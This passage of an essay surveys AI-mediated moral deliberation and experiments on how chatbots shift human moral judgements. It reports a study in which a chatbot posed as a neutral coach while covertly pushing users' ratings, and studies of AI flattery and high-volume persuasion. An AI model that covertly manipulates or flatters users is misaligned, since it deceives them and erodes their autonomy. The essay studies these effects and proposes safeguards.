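*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that combines two language models. Participants write down their opinions, and a generative model drafts several possible group statements. A reward model predicts how strongly participants would endorse each one. The participants criticise the result, and the system revises it in search of a statement most of them will accept. In terms of moral dialogue, the predicted endorsements serve as a choice function because they determine which draft goes forward.

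According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), Tessler and colleagues tested the system in April and May 2023 with a representative sample of 5,734 UK residents. Participants rated its statements above those of human mediators for quality, clarity, informativeness and fairness. Participants' views also converged more than in discussions without a mediator. The revised statements incorporated criticisms from the minority instead of simply repeating the majority's view.

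*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports that just over 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements. This lead is modest but notable for a system that can write a statement at almost no cost. However, the figure measures which text people liked better, and people can like a text that leaves the decision open. In the smart home, everyone might endorse "the house should keep young people safe while respecting the family's privacy", but that statement would not determine whether the house should call the police.

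Critics object to the aim as well as the method. Volpe (2025) argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself. He reads Habermas as treating consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discourse, not as its organising goal. Palomo Hernández (2025) points out that the optimisation target, the training data and the way of combining opinions each build in a view of what deliberation is for. Baum and Slavkovik make a similar complaint about voting, that a technical procedure can hide a moral choice.

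A successor paper, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), partly answers Volpe by broadening the idea of common ground. A mediator could write "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which gives people an agenda for later discussion or a question to vote on. For the smart home, this might read: "We agree that the parents should know. We disagree about whether a minor's drug use at home is serious enough for the police." This would be more useful than a vague consensus, and easier for a party to check because it attributes a definite position to each side.

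Another option is to give up the single statement. *Habermolt* (2026) describes two such approaches. Pol.is has participants vote on statements and uses clustering to map how their opinions divide. Fish and colleagues (2025) developed ways to select a set of statements that is guaranteed to represent people's opinions proportionally, so a minority gets its own statement instead of a clause in a shared one.

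It's also unclear who would take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* reports on another study, in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They saw no AI-written statements in that study, so experience with a good mediator might change their minds. But if sceptics stay away, even a perfect summary of the participants' views can misrepresent the public's.

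*Habermolt* addresses a different problem, participants' limited attention. A mediator can process thousands of opinions, but each person still has to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper proposes delegating the deliberation to AI representatives, which makes the language models' role similar to that of the Jiminy's avatars. Unlike an avatar with its fixed norms, a language model can improvise, which helps in unforeseen cases but also means it could concede something its principal never would have.

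### Letting a model read and a solver decide

In hybrid systems, a language model reads the text and extracts the norms, arguments or conflicts, and a conventional program then computes which arguments to accept. Giovannelli and Kent cite LLM-ASPIC+ (2025), which combines a language model with formal rules for defeasible reasoning, and a related 2025 system that uses argumentation to verify claims. The planned Dialogue Jiminy would also be a hybrid system.

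CHAL itself is partly a hybrid. The model writes the claims and suggests their strengths, but ordinary code ensures that no claim is stronger than the weakest thing it depends on. If a debater lowers its confidence in a piece of evidence from 0.8 to 0.3, every claim that needs this evidence drops to 0.3 or below, even if the model's output doesn't account for the connection. A model writing free prose could easily keep asserting a conclusion after abandoning the evidence for it.

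The solver guarantees only that its conclusions follow from the norms it receives, which may differ from the norms people stated. For example, the counsellor has a duty of confidentiality and a code under which she "may" disclose threats. The solver computes correctly in each of the following cases, but its conclusion depends on how the model translates the code. If the model correctly extracts a permission, the solver concludes that she can disclose or stay silent. If the model translates "may" as "must", the solver finds an unresolved moral dilemma. If the model misses the clause, the solver concludes that she has to keep the secret.

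Such errors also accumulate. If a model extracts each norm correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all twenty norms in a set right only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Many of the errors would be harmless, but in the smart speaker example, deleting one entry from the list of conflicts reversed the advice on whether to report a threat.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen provide a measurement of how reliably a model can extract one ingredient of an argument, the values it appeals to. They scored two labellings of the same text by dividing the number of values in both by the number of values in either, so that 1 means identical sets. They compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels with four others:

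| Compared with | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Itself, in a second run | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 | 0.55 |
| One of the researchers (100 explanations) | 0.53 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.53 |

If both sets contain five values, sharing three gives a score of 0.43 and sharing four gives 0.67, so the model and the researcher typically agreed on three or four values out of five. This level of agreement was good enough for comparing averages over thousands of debates, as Sachdeva and van Nuenen intended. Relying on it would be risky in a value-based framework like Bench-Capon's, where a single label can determine whether an attack succeeds. The model's labels were also not fully consistent when it repeated the task, so the same argument could succeed in one run and fail in another.

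People also label values differently from one another, and the study had only one human judge, so we cannot tell how much of the disagreement came from the model's errors. People can agree closely on a simpler task. In the study by Jin and colleagues, two trained coders sorted students' claims by whether they had reasons or qualifications, and reached a kappa of 0.87, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

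A model that can extract norms may still draw the wrong conclusions from them, which is why hybrids leave this step to a solver. The Reddit debates do not test this ability, because a model can assign blame plausibly without distinguishing an obligation from a permission or a violated duty from a cancelled one. Formal systems can supply the missing answer key. A tester could give a model the counsellor's case in prose, add the permission, then the duty to disclose, then a ranking, and check each answer against the solver's. Chisholm's four sentences would make a harder test. A model passes if it concludes that Jones, who is not going, should not tell his neighbours that he is coming, and if it can add that he ought to have gone. (The Jiminy's own logic drops the second conclusion, so the tester has to choose the formal system with care.)

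### What each kind of system can guarantee

| System | Can guarantee | Cannot guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Formal argumentation | The same norms, facts and ranking always yield the same acceptable arguments | That the norms cover the case, or that the ranking is fair |
| Models debating each other | Who speaks when, what each model sees, and when the debate stops | That another speaking order would give the same verdict, or that the stated reasons produced it |
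| A model mediating among people | That every opinion and criticism enters the system, and that people can reject the statement | That the statement represents them, or that it settles what to do |
| A model extracting norms for a solver | That the conclusion follows from the extracted norms | That those norms are what the parties meant |

The gap in the last row is the easiest to narrow, because the extracted norms are short and the people who stated them can read them. The counsellor would probably notice that her "may" had turned into "must". The parties could approve the list before the solver runs, and anyone who later disputes the result can point to the line they think is wrong. But checking the list takes time and attention that delegating to a model was supposed to save, and if there are hundreds of norms, stakeholders may approve them without reading them.

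## What a moral dialogue with a machine does to a person's own judgement

A stakeholder who approves a list of extracted norms without reading it at least stated those norms herself. Someone who discusses a moral question with a machine may come away with a new judgement, and it is less clear whether that judgement is her own.

People can change their minds in conversation without losing their moral autonomy. Suppose the mother in the smart home plans to report her son, but drops the plan when a chatbot tells her that a police record would keep him out of college. If she later learns that the claim is false and returns to her original view, she was responding to a reason. If she keeps the new view and can give no other reason for it, she may have been swayed by the chatbot's fluency, flattery or repetition.

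### A sparring partner and a Socratic assistant

In *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning*, Modgil proposes that people and machines work through moral questions together by exchanging arguments. He starts from Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's view that reasoning evolved for producing and judging arguments in communication, the theory that Pecher tested on language models. If this is why people reason better in groups, a machine could supply counterarguments for someone who has nobody to argue with.

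Modgil expects the exchange to improve the machine's decisions too. A system that learns values by observing people will copy their mistakes, and on new questions people often don't know what is right. He therefore wants "value deliberation" dialogues in which the machine contributes information and forecasts, and people contribute values.

The machine has to keep a public record of what each side has claimed, and support any premise that the person questions. It should also point out gaps in the arguments. In one of Modgil's examples, Paul says that nobody should publish a story about Tony Blair's affair, because Blair is no longer a public figure. Trevor replies that Blair is a UN envoy. Trevor has not said what follows from that, so the machine should prompt Paul to ask him.

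The person must also be able to argue about priorities, which the eight-stage deliberation protocol does not allow. Modgil treats an argument for preferring A to B as an attack on B's attack on A. If the mother explains why her son's privacy outweighs the law in this case, the legal argument does not defeat the privacy argument unless someone rebuts her explanation.

All this assumes that both sides want the right decision, but a company may have designed its chatbot for something else. The evidence is also indirect. Modgil cites psychological research on people reasoning in groups and a dialogue system that helped clinicians decide who should receive donated organs, but neither shows that people judge better after arguing with a machine. The main lesson from the dialogue system was that clinicians often needed critical questions specific to medicine rather than general-purpose ones.

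In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) worries more about dependence. He rejects ethical advisors that work out from a user's values what she should do. She can refuse the advice, but she need not understand how it follows from her values, and without the advisor she would decide no better than before. His alternative, SocrAI, gives no verdicts but questions the answers the user proposes. If the mother says that she should call the police because drugs ruin lives, it might ask what evidence she has about marijuana, and whether a police record would improve her son's life. Over time, she should learn to ask such questions herself.

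Lara's design has several requirements:

- The assistant assesses how the user reasons (her facts, concepts and logic) and takes no side between moral values.
- It has no human or animal form and does not imitate emotions, because attachment could make users dependent on it or easier to manipulate.
- The user can pause at any time to ask where its information comes from and what authority the source has.

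He concedes that many users will find the questioning unpleasant, and that only people who want to examine their beliefs will put up with it. His argument is philosophical, and he reports no trial of the assistant. Neutrality is also harder than the design suggests, since an assistant that only asks questions still has to choose which ones. Questions about the son's career and about whom else his dealer supplies push the mother in opposite directions.

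### A neutral coach with a hidden aim

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested a chatbot that outwardly resembled a Socratic assistant. In its prompt, they described it as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and told it to ask people for their reasons and raise new considerations through questions and comparisons. They also instructed it to move people's judgements in a particular direction and never to say so.

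Fifty-three people at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23, each read eight scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They rated how immoral the conduct was from 1 to 9 and how much punishment it deserved, then rated the same scenario again after a five-minute chat with a chatbot. For four of the scenarios, the chatbot discussed the case and tried to change the rating, arguing for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, the chat was about something harmless, such as whether cats are better than dogs. Forty-seven participants rated the scenarios once more 14 to 16 days later.

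| Average immorality rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Harmless chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The immediate shifts were about half a point towards leniency and one and a quarter points towards strictness. Teng and colleagues say the effect grew over the two weeks, but the last two columns do not differ significantly. Ratings of deserved punishment changed little and inconsistently.

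Five minutes of thinking about a case might soften extreme ratings whatever the chatbot says. The design can't separate this from the effect of the chatbot's arguments, because the chatbot always pushed people towards the opposite end of the scale, so both averages moved towards the middle. The harmless chats don't rule it out either, because they were not about the cases. A chatbot that tried to make high ratings even higher would be a better test. Teng and colleagues did check whether extreme ratings drift back by chance. Comparable ratings in the harmless condition stayed steady during the session, but the high ones fell over the following two weeks. The lasting effect of the arguments for leniency is therefore probably smaller than the table suggests.

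It is also uncertain whether participants noticed the attempt. Teng and colleagues infer that they were unaware of the influence because they found the two kinds of chatbot about equally likeable and convincing. But people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like that person. Asking participants directly at the end would have been more informative.

### Reasons, volume and flattery

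In much larger experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was a machine. Most of the conversations were about British policy. The AI systems shifted agreement by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. In a separate study, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised donations by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

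Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation study, its effect on a new donation was no longer detectable.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. Its messages averaged 294 words, and the debaters' averaged 54. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several explanations. A person who hears more claims may be more likely to meet the one argument that matters to her, in which case she is responding to a reason. Or she may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, which is closer to being moved by fluency. Their data cannot separate these explanations.

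Researchers can test the role of reasons more directly by removing them from the advice. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Everyone first read advice that ChatGPT had written in 2022. Some versions included an argument and others only the recommendation, and some attributed the advice to an unnamed "moral advisor". The table gives the share of people who thought it right to push the stranger.

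| Stated source | Argument included | Advice to push | Advice not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |

The advice had a large effect on people's judgements, and the study detected no further effect from the argument. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any way out of a dilemma and justify their choice afterwards. This explanation isn't specific to machines, although a chatbot makes such advice available at any hour.

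Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tried to distinguish deferring to an AI from being convinced by its reasons, using everyday conflicts between self-interest and helping others. In one of three studies, the model gave good reasons, no reasons or absurd reasons for its recommendation. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, but absurd reasons seemed to make the advice less persuasive. They conclude that people defer to each answer as long as it seems good enough.

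Their other results complicate this conclusion, because deference normally depends on how far one trusts the source. People followed the model as much as a human philosopher they trusted more, and the model's earlier bad advice made no difference. The evidence for deference is therefore mixed. A recommendation without reasons may also remind people of reasons they already have. Someone who reads "pick up the litter" hardly needs an explanation, so her agreement may still rest on her own reasons.

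Distrusting an AI's moral advice offers little protection against its influence. People are wary of moral advice from AI, especially utilitarian advice, according to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*. But *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) summarises a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries in which participants trusted human advisors more and still tended to move their judgements towards the AI's advice.

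Flattery is harder to detect in experiments of this kind because it may leave a judgement unchanged. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided without discussing it. The model affirmed the person's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors, and never openly challenged them. People rated the model as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors.

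Participants donated an average of £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. These differences were not statistically significant, although the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. When Maier and colleagues put the decision to the model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, its suggestions averaged about £37, almost the same as those of the human advisors, apparently because it adapted to the people it was advising.

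The lack of an effect on donations is reassuring about manipulation but less so about judgement, because a person who brings a half-considered plan to a flattering advisor may leave with the same plan and more confidence in it. The participants who saw their advisor as more agreeable also saw it as less manipulative, so they were probably not on guard. Flattery can also have effects outside the laboratory. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes experiments in which flattering advice affected how people felt about their relationships, and others in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation.

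None of these experiments isolates the effect of repeated conversations, although people may return to the same chatbot many times. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repetition would sustain the effects they found or add to them.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Showing people the machine's arguments seems to protect them only from obvious nonsense. Absurd reasons put Landes's participants off, but people seem to miss ordinary falsehoods. In the persuasion experiments, the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation with people's sense that the partner had made things up (r = 0.05), and false claims were as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as true ones. Showing the arguments is still useful, because people can't challenge a premise they haven't seen.

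There is better evidence for equal speaking rights, provided that they cover the speed and length of messages as well as turns. Hackenburg and colleagues had the two sides take strict turns, and the AI still won. In one condition, they also limited the AI to human speed and length, about 55 words and 92 seconds per message, and its 4.1-point lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. Speed and length were limited together, so the experiment does not show which mattered more. Even with these limits, the AI matched a very good human persuader, which is still a lot of influence over someone who came for help with a decision.

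A neutral machine would be attractive if users could verify its neutrality, but the Hong Kong chatbot was neutral only in its manner. With an openly partisan machine, people at least know which way to expect it to push, but it is doubtful whether this helps. Teng and colleagues cite a study in which biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after an explicit warning about the bias. Telling people only that their adviser was a machine did not noticeably weaken the influence of its advice about the trolley. Two openly partisan machines on opposite sides might work better, since each could strengthen its case by exposing the other's false claims, but none of these experiments tested that arrangement.

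The power to contest a premise is central to Modgil's proposal, and Lara's pause button is a version of it. It is also the safeguard with the least evidence behind it. Participants in the Hong Kong and British experiments could object to anything, and many still changed their minds. However, neither experiment required the machine to defend or withdraw a challenged claim, as the nurse had to do in the deliberation about heart medicine. This power would also be hard to use, because an unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, in a median of six turns, and a person could challenge only a few of them. A language model can also easily replace a withdrawn claim with another plausible one.

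An experiment could test this safeguard and also separate the effect of the chatbot's reasons from other influences. All participants would discuss a moral case with the same chatbot, which would rely on one false premise. Half of them would have a command that forces the chatbot to give a source for a claim or retract it. The researchers would then tell everyone which premise was false and ask for a new judgement. Those who had relied on the premise should change their minds again, while those who had merely gone along with the chatbot might not. Participants would then judge a new case without help, since Lara's assistant is supposed to improve the decisions people make on their own.
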